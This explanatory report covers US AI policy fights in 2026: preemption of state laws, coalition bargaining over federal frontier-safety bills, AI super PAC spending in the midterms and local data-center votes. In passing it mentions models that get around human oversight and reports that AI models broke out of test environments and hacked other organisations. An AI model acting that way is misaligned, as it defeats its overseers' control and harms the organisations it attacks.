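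The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 was much longer, with 34 principles under five themes: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrated power, protecting human experience, human agency and liberty, and corporate accountability. According to AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), the signatories want labels on AI-generated content, a ban on legal personhood for AI, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. Bannon and Beck signed again, alongside Public Citizen, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several faith groups. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, helped coordinate the declaration.

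The declaration had 34 principles, enough to include something for every member. Signing it was more ambitious than opposing a moratorium because the signatories had to endorse shared goals. But they didn't have to write a bill, rank the principles or choose an agency to enforce them, so they were not yet an enacting coalition.

Humans First made a narrower and more practical request in a letter to Trump on 15 May 2026. It asked for an executive order requiring "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier models before release, and compared such models to nuclear materials and aircraft. Axios reported that even administration officials who supported testing had backed away from government approval.

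More than 60 people signed, including Bannon, Steinhauser, the Humans First chair Amy Kremer and about three dozen church leaders. Van Beek and Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies also signed, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. The signatories were much less varied than the declaration's, probably because Humans First wanted Trump to hear from his own supporters.

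Trump cancelled the signing of his order on AI testing six days after receiving the letter, and the version he signed in June kept testing voluntary. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) mentions a Future of Life Institute poll in which 79% of Republican voters favoured government testing before release, so public support evidently wasn't enough. Daniel Schiff, a policy researcher at Purdue University, doubted that the letter alone would change anything. He gave more weight to the growing organisation behind it, which could fund candidates and talk to church groups, in WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*.

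### Suspicion on the right

Other conservatives support preemption. In January, Independent Women (2026) published a letter supporting a temporary version, signed by leaders of Americans for Prosperity and Americans for Tax Reform. Some also suspect that the left is behind Republican AI bills. According to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*, Cruz had blamed the July defeat partly on "radical left-wing groups", without mentioning the Republican governors.

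The most detailed version of this charge is the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026). It reports that Encode and another nonprofit, the Secure AI Project, promoted similar bills in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee that would make AI companies publish safety plans. In Nebraska, the groups hired the same law firm within days of each other in January and spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying by mid-March. In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, who introduced a bill days later. Encode has received money from the liberal billionaire Pierre Omidyar. The Secure AI Project's leader, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, is a major Democratic donor.

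Encode replied that it is nonpartisan and works with both parties. The Secure AI Project said that much of the interest came from the politicians themselves. Public records support the claim that the two groups coordinated, but they can't show whether the Republican sponsors would have written such bills anyway, since advocates often give money to politicians who already agree with them.

The suspicion matters because an unlikely ally persuades legislators only if they think it reached its position independently. Legislators could easily believe this of the Republican governors and attorneys general in 2025, since the moratorium threatened those officials' own powers. Independence is harder to judge on a state bill when safety groups have hired the lobbyists, donated to the sponsor and paid for the poll that shows public support. These groups could ease some of the suspicion by naming their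 donors, but the Secure AI Project doesn't disclose its own.

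## Why is agreeing on a federal law harder?

In 2025, the alliance against preemption twice defeated clauses that gave most of its members nothing in return. In June 2026, supporters of a single national AI law began offering concessions. Two proposals appeared within a week, one aimed at people worried about catastrophic risk and the other at people worried about children and artists. Members who had agreed that preemption was bad now had to decide what would make it acceptable, and they disagreed.

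In March, the White House had asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The White House was sceptical of any bill that put strict requirements on companies, as Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports.

### What the June draft offered

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Two more members from each party joined them. Obernolte's office asked experts and the public for comments before the two introduced a formal bill. According to a commentary by LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support an AI bill that preempted state laws. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities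 had moved her to act.

The draft was 269 pages long. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes its main safety duties, which would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue:

- **Assessing catastrophic risk.** A developer would have to publish a framework explaining whether its models could pose a "foreseeable and material risk" of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. It would also have to publish the thresholds it used to decide.
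- **Managing that risk.** The framework would cover the security of unpublished model weights, the response to serious incidents, and the dangers of models that the company uses internally, including models that get around human oversight.
- **Paying for violations.** Fines would reach $1 million a day, rather than SB 53's $1 million per violation.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also lists incident reporting, whistleblower protections, and independent verification organisations to check developers' work. The audits would be twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), whereas the Illinois law requires them once a year.

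The draft would also have written CAISI, the federal testing centre, into law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office places the centre at the start of the bill, beside the definitions. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a provision borrowed from an older bipartisan bill would have the commerce secretary appoint a director to oversee evaluations of AI systems from the United States and its competitors. This mattered to safety advocates because a later administration would find it harder to close a centre established by Congress.

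In exchange, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. They would keep their laws on how people and companies use AI. Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarking. It also said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general would help enforce the national version.

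Roll Call notes that the bill does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft would leave the three frontier laws in place, but DLA Piper thought it could preempt them. DLA Piper's reading is more convincing, given the list from Trahan's office.

The line between development and use was also unclear, as American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* notes. Suppose a state wants to stop chatbots from encouraging teenagers to harm themselves. A law that fines companies for offering such a chatbot would probably regulate use. A law with the same purpose that requires developers to train the model to refuse such conversations could count as regulating development.

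### Why safety groups refused

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake". State AI laws currently set a minimum that other states can build on, and Carson said the draft "turns it into a federal ceiling". He described state lawmakers as a backstop who had protected families while Congress stalled.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was friendlier. He praised the draft's bipartisanship and its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". He thought existing state laws did far more than the draft for child safety and consumers.

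Groups with other priorities also objected to the draft. Public Citizen called it a "disastrous proposal", according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward*. Tech Times reports that labour unions and consumer advocates opposed it, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

The draft was a mild version of the deal that could have separated Carson from Public Citizen, but the two stayed together. One reason may be that state laws already gave safety advocates much of what the draft offered. It would have added larger fines, more frequent audits and a permanent testing centre, but barred states from going further for three years.

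That loss depends on what the states would otherwise have done, and in 2026 they were passing AI laws. In May the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. Illinois enacted its audit requirement the month after the draft appeared.

Americans for Responsible Innovation also ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose "a ban on state AI legislation". According to Leicht in *The Flood*, the advertisements left out the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

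The campaign began a few days before Trahan published the draft, so the first ads could not have been responding to the final text. Even so, the images don't match the bill very well, because harms like these mostly come from how people use AI, which the draft left to the states. Opponents could answer that the development clause would apply more broadly in practice than its drafters intended. Americans for Responsible Innovation was again fighting preemption with arguments about familiar harms, as safety groups had done in 2025, but this time the bill contained much of what those groups wanted.

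Leicht, who openly liked the draft, argues that its safety gains "would unmistakably be real". The draft would have turned the most ambitious state laws into national ones and made them easier to enforce. LawAI, whose analysis had helped defeat the 2025 compromise, wanted legislation as soon as possible and treated the draft as something to improve.

Leicht also concedes that the bill would probably have failed anyway, so the safety groups may have lost little by rejecting it. The greater worry in *The Flood* is that what happened to Trahan might discourage proposals from politicians who care about frontier safety but disagree with the usual advocates on copyright, privacy or jobs.

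### Paying some members and not others

On 10 June, Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that White House officials were negotiating with senators over a package that would block state AI regulation for three years. In return, Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal age-verification rule, and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people's voices and likenesses from AI imitation.

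A package like this can split an alliance even if the alliance as a whole would lose. Suppose four groups each value their state laws at 10. The package gives child-safety groups something worth 15 and artists something worth 12, but it gives unions and safety advocates nothing. Together the four would gain 27 and lose 40. But the child-safety groups would be 5 better off and the artists 2 better off, so both have a reason to accept. Unions and safety advocates would each be 10 worse off, and they could keep their partners only by offering them something better.

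A negotiator also doesn't need to satisfy every group, only to get enough votes. They would therefore start with the groups whose support wins over the most legislators, such as child safety groups, since child safety has champions in both parties. This puts AI safety advocates at a disadvantage if their own cause wins over few.

Senator Marsha Blackburn was the most important person attracted by the offer, and she led the drafting. She had abandoned the 2025 compromise because its exemptions for children and musicians looked unreliable. The new package was better for both groups because federal law would protect them directly, so Blackburn could support it without changing her priorities.

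Free speech groups refused the trade. Digital-rights organisations already feared age checks, so they saw the concession itself as a harm. Public Citizen opposes all preemption, so it could not accept a trade of this kind either. Safety advocates would have had even less reason to accept, because the package would have suspended state laws on frontier AI without replacing them with federal ones.

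Obernolte and Trahan's draft had the opposite problem. It offered concessions to safety advocates but gave child-safety groups and unions little of what they had asked for. Leicht doubts that most of the alliance would ever accept preemption in exchange for narrow rules on frontier AI. The groups could all reject both offers, but any offer that satisfied some of them would have meant a loss for the others. A package with concessions for every group would have required a lot from the companies that wanted preemption.

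### Wait for better terms, or settle early?

Some safety groups think they should defeat early deals because later ones will be better. Leicht, a critic of this strategy, describes it as a belief that time is on the movement's side. States keep passing laws, so the movement's position without a deal improves each year. Voters also care more about AI than they used to, so supporting preemption is riskier for politicians.

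The strategy also protects the alliance. In Leicht's account, its defenders expect Democrats to lead on technology regulation and think no Democrat can build a majority against unions, child-safety groups and public opinion. A safety group that traded away those partners' state laws might get one bill and then have nobody to help defend it. Leicht takes this argument seriously, and calls the broad alliance the perfect vehicle for delay.

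An alliance built to delay federal legislation may be unable to support a good bill. If one is introduced, the safety groups will have to win over partners who have heard for two years that preemption is unacceptable.

*A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, an essay Leicht wrote a few months after the moratorium's defeat, makes the fullest case for settling early. Leicht accepts that safety advocates are gaining on the pro-industry camp, but expects voters' growing attention to AI to lead to laws on jobs and children that do nothing about catastrophic risk.

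Safety advocates might hope to add their own clauses to those laws. Leicht expects the clauses to disappear in the final negotiations:

1. A child-safety or jobs bill gets close to passing, with a frontier safety clause attached.
2. Companies or a hesitant legislator ask for that clause to go.
3. The bill's main supporters have to choose between the clause and the bill, and they choose the bill.

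Leicht thinks super PAC money makes this worse. A group such as Leading the Future may not be able to stop a popular child-safety law, but it can attack one technical clause that few voters have heard of. Child-safety groups and unions might then conclude that working with safety advocates draws attacks, and stop inviting them to meetings.

Leicht therefore proposed a trade between safety advocates and the pro-industry camp before the midterms, building on an earlier suggestion by the policy writer Dean Ball. Federal rules for frontier AI would be narrow but strong, with at least light testing before release or some basic regulation of the largest companies. Preemption of state laws would be selective, though somewhat broader than the safety rules. Copying SB 53 into federal law wouldn't be enough, because advocates already had it. The June draft fits this outline fairly closely.

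The talks would have to start privately. Safety groups with close ties to the alliance could voice mild reservations in public while telling congressional offices that they wouldn't fight the bill. Leicht admits that advocates would damage their relationships with their partners if the talks became known and then collapsed. That risk seems larger than Leicht allows, because a union that discovered these private assurances would have good reason to distrust the safety groups when asked to sign the next joint letter.

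Whether to settle now or wait depends on guesses about a law's terms, its odds of passing and whether its frontier clauses would survive. As an invented example, suppose a deal now is worth 10 to safety advocates and has a 30% chance of passing, while a law next year would be worth 20 and has a 40% chance. Waiting is then worth 8 on average and settling only 3. But if negotiators would remove the frontier clauses two times out of three, and the law is worthless to safety advocates without them, waiting is worth only about 2.7. The two sides focus on different guesses. Supporters of waiting point to better terms and better odds, while Leicht mainly argues that the clauses won't survive.

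### From a ceiling to a floor

The terms changed quickly after June. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that on 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of their draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its duties increase with the developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the bill's sponsors wanted uniform standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The bill would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, a narrower restriction than the draft's ban on all state laws about development.

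Congress was slow regardless of what the coalitions wanted. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September and none had reached the House floor. Most bills on any subject fail, so disagreement within the alliance can't fully explain the lack of a federal law.

Senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, considered the most likely route to a law that year, but they disagreed about how far it should go. Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Commerce Committee, posted her concerns on social media on 9 September and published her own framework by early October. In response, Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that a federal law could help consumers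 and industry only if it replaced the state laws. Cantwell had led the Democrats' fight against the 2025 moratorium, so this demand was a poor starting point for a compromise.

On 19 November, sixteen days after the midterms, House members released two plans that would leave stronger state laws in force, an approach lawyers call floor preemption. If a federal floor gave companies 72 hours to report an incident, a state could still require a report within 24 hours. A federal ceiling would bar states from setting a shorter deadline, so the limit would be 72 hours everywhere.

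One plan is to revise the FRONTIER Act so that its limits on states become a floor, according to a summary Trahan released. Trahan described the other changes in an essay, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026). Independent evaluators would work inside the largest labs, developers would have to report near misses as well as serious incidents, and the government could order a company that failed to control catastrophic risk to fix or pause a model. These changes go well beyond SB 53. In the essay, Trahan calls the July bill's requirements "table stakes", the least anyone should now expect.

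The other plan is the SAFE AI Act, from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), sets out mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties, and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Maloy's support shows that a Republican can back both strong federal rules and state powers. At the end of November, both plans were still summaries without full legislative text.

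| Proposal | Effect on state laws | What it offers | Who gains least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | No state laws on model development for three years | Frontier safety duties, audits, a permanent testing centre | Unions, child-safety groups |
| White House offer, June | No state AI regulation for three years | Laws on children's safety, likenesses and age checks | Safety advocates, unions |
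| FRONTIER Act, July | No new state duties on transparency, audits or incident reports | Frontier safety duties that grow with company size | Unions, child-safety groups |
| FRONTIER Act, November summary | Stronger state laws survive | Evaluators inside labs, near-miss reports, power to pause models | Companies that want one set of rules |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November | Stronger state laws survive | Safety frameworks, penalties, an emergency power to stop models | Companies that want one set of rules |

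The last column shows the drawback of the change. Under a floor, companies would have to follow the federal rules and still check what each state had added. CCIA estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Roughly $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends heavily on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption. But the complaint about a patchwork of state laws has some basis, as CCIA also counted 131 state AI bills that became law in 2025.

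The change could also lose Republican votes. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support preemption, and Trahan's revision removes most of what he wanted, so she can't assume he will keep supporting the bill.

So far, the supporters of waiting have been right that the terms would improve. Within six months, the proposals went from a three-year ban on state laws about AI development to no ban on stronger state laws, and the safety duties became stricter. Leicht's fear that the campaign against Trahan would frighten politicians away also looks exaggerated. Trahan returned with a tougher bill and three other members of Congress offered one of their own, though nobody can count the politicians who may have stayed silent because of the campaign.

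It is harder to credit the revision to the safety groups' decision to reject the June draft and wait. Trahan attributes it to months of feedback and to the technology's growing risks. During those months, AI models broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Democrats had also just won control of Congress, in an election that AI did not decide, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026). The groups could not have counted on the AI incidents or the Democratic win when they rejected the draft.

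Leicht's central prediction is still untested. Both November plans are mainly about frontier safety, so negotiators can't drop the frontier clauses as minor additions. But Trahan also argues in the essay that, besides protection from disaster, Americans want to know who is responsible when an AI agent hurts them and whether they will still have a job in five years. If Congress adds those subjects to the bill, the safety clauses will compete with them for votes.

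### What a Democratic Congress can change

Democrats will control both chambers when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Hashim thinks strong AI legislation has become much more likely. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the new majorities could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

Democrats can now keep a bare moratorium off the agenda, but they can't pass a law alone. On Hashim's count the morning after the election, they might hold 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. President Trump can also veto any bill, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so on the same count Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29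 Republican representatives.

A federal law probably needs Trump's signature, and he wants a light national standard that replaces state rules. Members of the alliance who are content with state laws lose little if talks fail. Their main risk is that the Justice Department wins its lawsuits against the states. Safety advocates who want the government to have the power to pause dangerous models have more reason to bargain, because the main state laws don't grant that power.

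If Trump offered to sign a bill with that power in exchange for a ceiling on state laws, safety advocates would face the same choice as in June, but with much more to gain. Unions and child-safety groups would still give up state laws and get little in return.

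## What did campaign money do in the 2026 elections?

AI groups spent more than $70 million on the 2026 elections for Congress. In close races, most candidates backed by the AI industry lost, as did most Republicans backed by safety groups. The results followed party more closely than AI policy, except in local votes on data centers, where both Democratic and Republican areas turned against the industry.

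### The networks

Leading the Future, the main campaigner against state AI laws, started with about $100 million and copied its method from the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024, a crypto super PAC called Fairshake built up a huge fund and used it to punish candidates who wanted stricter rules and support friendly candidates in both parties. Leading the Future has an arm for Democrats, called Think Big, and one for Republicans, called American Mission.

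American Mission's ads don't have to mention AI. Texas Tribune (2026) describes one that promoted Chris Gober, a Republican running for a House seat, as a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China". The group spent about $372,000 on the ad, and Gober won the nomination. Ads like this may help elect a member of Congress who is grateful to the group, but a win doesn't show that voters share the group's views on AI.

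Public First, the rival network, also has separate arms for Democrats (Jobs and Democracy) and Republicans (Defending Our Values). According to a news report that Rep. Lieu's office republished, the two networks disagree less than their quarrels suggest. Both accept some guardrails and want to protect children online, but they disagree mainly over preemption.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together mostly attack candidates. Guardrails Alliance spends against candidates whom Leading the Future has supported. Its first three targets for November are the Republicans Aaron Flint and Jay Feely and the Democrat Jimmy Gomez (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending and targeted only Republicans. It is led by Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy.

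### How much did they spend?

There are two main counts of the campaign money. Transformer's tracker stood at $72.3 million on 6 November, according to Gage, with $27.9 million from the pro-industry side and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules. It relies on Federal Election Commission filings. Its journalists check each addition, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. The writer Molly White runs the other tracker, Tech Influence Watch. Stan reported its total as $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

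The trackers probably differ in which groups they include and how quickly they add filings. In South Carolina's Senate race, for example, Transformer recorded $3.2 million from Leading the Future's network for the Republican Darline Graham. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nearly $4.1 million in AI money, and some news reports said $4.8 million. Transformer's total may therefore be slightly low, but Transformer counts the two sides separately. White's headline figure of $250 million includes about $170 million from crypto.

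Neither total covers state elections, where Meta's super PACs mainly operate, so they leave out Leading the Future's support for Byron Donalds, a candidate for governor of Florida (WYSU, 2026).

Estimates of spending on a single House primary, Alex Bores's in New York, vary even more. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) counts all the pro-safety super PACs and reports $19 million spent for Bores and $8 million against him. Sledge counts only Leading the Future and Public First. Public First spent about $12 million on the race according to Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, or about $15 million according to Stan.

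| Source | Date in 2026 | Scope | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gage, from Transformer's tracker | 6 November | AI super PACs, all federal races | $72.3 million |
| Stan, from White's tracker | 5 November | AI super PACs, 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million |
| Transformer | Early June | Bores race, before the last weeks of spending | $9.7 million |
| Rogelberg | 26 June | Bores race, all AI super PACs | $27 million |
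| Sledge | 29 October | Bores race, the two largest networks only | $21.3 million |

If Rogelberg's figure is right, this one primary took more than a third of the $72.3 million.

### The fight over Alex Bores

New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, is so Democratic that the primary effectively decides who goes to Congress. Bores, a state assembly member, was running for the seat Jerry Nadler was giving up. In November 2025, Leading the Future announced that it would stop him because of his work on the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. It also promised to "aggressively oppose" politicians around the country who did anything similar.

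The threat was therefore aimed mostly at other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future wanted to show that anyone who led a push for regulation without the industry's input would become a target. Public First wanted to show that such people could count on its support. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warned that if the industry crushed him, future politicians would be less likely to regulate AI. The post also complained that the attack ads avoided AI safety and instead criticised Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company co-founded by one of Leading the Future's backers.

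On 23 June, Bores finished second of five candidates, a few thousand votes behind another assembly member, Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. But Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, wanted a moratorium on building data centers. In his victory speech he told both AI camps, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

Nathan Calvin of Encode said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that a backlash lifted him. That may be partly true, but Bores's supporters outspent his attackers by more than two to one, so their ads could equally explain his rise. The attacks may not explain his defeat either. Lasher was the favourite from the start, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to support him. AI had also ranked only 29th in importance out of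 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research poll of more than 6,000 people.

Brad Carson of Public First called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory" because it showed how much money safety advocates could raise. Kovacevich replied, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." Public First did fail at what it had spent the money on, but Leading the Future seems to have come out worse. It had spent $8 million against Bores, and the winner, Lasher, also supported AI regulation and later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it wouldn't be crazy to argue that the group should have backed Bores. A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack another candidate in this way.

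### The November results

Leading the Future then became cautious. Sledge found that the two largest networks had put $50.7 million into primaries and that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the group received no new donations in the third quarter. It spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, even though he co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

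| Network | Main candidates in November | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | For Graham, Flint and Laurie Buckhout in competitive races | All three lost; its other candidates won safe seats, and Jared Moskowitz won in Florida |
| Public First, Democrats | For Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks and Scott Wiener | All won |
| Public First, Republicans | For Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer, Alex Mealer and Pete Ricketts | Only Ricketts won |
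| Guardrails Alliance | Against Jon Husted, Flint, Feely, Buckhout and Gomez | All five lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Against Husted, Roger Marshall, Juan Ciscomani, Tom Barrett, Derrick Van Orden and Rob Bresnahan | All six lost |
| Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative pro-AI group | For Susan Collins, Mike Rogers, Ashley Hinson and Marshall | All four lost |

Win rates can mislead, because a super PAC can improve its record by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of Fairshake, which claimed a success rate of about 92%. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future's victories in safe seats are similarly uninformative.

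The two attacking groups defeated ten people between them. Gage's score of "11 for 11" counts Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, twice because both groups opposed him.

### Was it money, party or AI?

Nine of those ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, so many of them would probably have lost anyway. The tenth, Gomez, was a California Democrat who lost to Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist. A Democratic wave can't explain his loss, but voters may have preferred her for reasons unrelated to AI. His race, Flint's and Feely's were all too close to call the next morning, so even a small campaign might have changed the result.

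Florida's 25th District is the best comparison, because the usual party roles were reversed there. Leading the Future supported Moskowitz, a Democrat, and Public First supported Singer, a Republican. Moskowitz won. If AI policy had mattered more than party, Singer, the safety network's candidate, should have done better, though one race is weak evidence.

The Democratic wave explains less of Wiener's victory, since his San Francisco seat was going to a Democrat anyway. Public First gave another $3 million in October to a super PAC supporting him, but he was also a well-known state senator, so the money may not have been decisive.

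The industry's largest loss was in South Carolina, a Republican state, where Annie Andrews unexpectedly beat Graham after calling her "Data Center Darline". Data centers may have contributed to the result. But Andrews's ads also portrayed Graham as a puppet of Trump who cared more about his data center than about the cost of living, so voters' opposition to the data center can't be separated from their opposition to Trump and high prices.

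Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans whose defeats were known by the day after the election were "AI boosters" on its scorecard. But congressional Republicans support data centers more than Democrats do, averaging 3.64 out of 5 compared with 1.97, so a wave against Republicans would remove many boosters whatever voters thought about AI.

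Big donors with other interests did badly that night too. Crypto groups spent $64 million trying to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, but he beat Husted. Gioino (2026) reports in *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* that Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas, and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races.

### The data center votes

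Local ballot measures are better evidence on the issue itself because they don't ask voters to choose a party. On election day, communities in ten states voted on 41 measures affecting data centers, and 40 went against the industry. Voters approved 27 measures restricting or opposing development and rejected 13 that would have helped it (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement.

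Ohio had 21 of the data center measures and Illinois had seven. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists four Ohio communities that banned data centers using more than 25 megawatts and five that banned them outright. Some of the Illinois measures were only advisory. Voters worried about water, electricity, land and noise.

The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said at a Newsweek event that there was little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that passed restrictions. The wave is therefore a poor explanation for these results. The 41 communities aren't a random sample, though, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where people are already angry about a project. The votes are also weak evidence of what people think about frontier safety rules, since someone can oppose a noisy building next door without having a view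 on how a lab tests its models.

Opposing a data center didn't always help a candidate either. In June, Utah representative Blake Moore defeated a Republican challenger who had attacked his position on a huge local data center. Moore hadn't opposed the project, but said local communities should have a say over its water use.

### How much did voters care?

Polls seem to differ on how much AI and data centers mattered to voters. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centers were a major factor for over half, though not the most crucial issue. But Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%.

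The pollsters probably measured different things. A voter can call prices, corruption and data centers all major factors but still name prices as the main one. So AI mattered to many voters but was the main reason for few votes. Cygnal's respondents still named AI companies and data centers, alongside health insurers and drug companies, as industries Democrats should crack down on.

CBS also found that most people who opposed data centers voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed having one nearby but still voted overwhelmingly for their own party. So the issue probably strengthened voters' preferences more often than it changed them, although a few voters who switched parties could have decided the closest races.

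### What happens to a two-party safety coalition?

Public First wanted AI safety champions in both parties, but only one of its five main Republican candidates won. That is a problem because a federal law still needs Republican votes in the Senate. The losses don't show that Republican voters rejected AI safety. Marques, for instance, won his Republican primary in Alabama with $960,000 of help from Public First, then lost to a Democrat.

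Groups that attack candidates may have made it harder for Public First to persuade Republicans that safety isn't a Democratic cause. By late October, AI-sceptic groups had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and under $1 million attacking Democrats (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). Transformer counts both Tomorrow Together and Public First as "pro-safety", and a Republican senator may also group them together.

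The industry split its money more evenly, spending $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. Hashim and Irwin suspect that Leading the Future will be much more partisan in 2028. If it mostly backs Republicans while safety groups mostly attack them, Republicans who want safety rules will face pressure from both.

A coalition can still find Republicans to work with. Doug Fiefia, whose AI transparency bill the White House had opposed, won his race for the Utah state Senate in June while openly criticising AI super PACs. Leicht recommends many separate safety funds with different politics, so that a Republican could take money from a fund that has no ties to the Democratic establishment. Leicht admits that one large network can concentrate its money better, but thinks extra money adds little once a candidate has a message that works and enough support to stick to it.

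### Does heavy spending scare candidates off?

Leicht also argues that AI money turns every race it touches into a race about AI, which makes politicians avoid the subject. By this account, congressional leaders have encouraged members not to take a stand, and some candidates have refused to engage with AI policy, though Leicht doesn't name any of them. Leicht adds that a big donation attracts counterspending, which can cancel it out at a fraction of the cost.

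The second claim has better support. Leading the Future's attack on Bores drew more than twice as much money to his side, and Guardrails Alliance later chose its targets from the candidates Leading the Future backed.

The claim about silence fits the autumn campaign less well. Brown made data centers central to his campaign and called Husted "the face of data centers". In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed called for a ban on superintelligent AI three weeks before winning a Senate seat. Lasher, whose primary had just drawn $27 million in campaign money, demanded tougher federal rules.

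But these candidates were taking popular positions. Leicht's warning may still apply to politicians who propose a compromise, as Trahan did in June.

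## Should safety advocates ally with other causes?

Voters in both Democratic and Republican areas turned against data centers in November 2026, and child safety has long had supporters in both parties. Catastrophic risk has no comparable support. Some safety advocates therefore want to ally with campaigners on jobs, children, bias, surveillance and data centers, while others fear that these causes would crowd out their own. The evidence for working together on a particular bill is much stronger than the evidence for merging into one movement.

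### The case for a wide alliance

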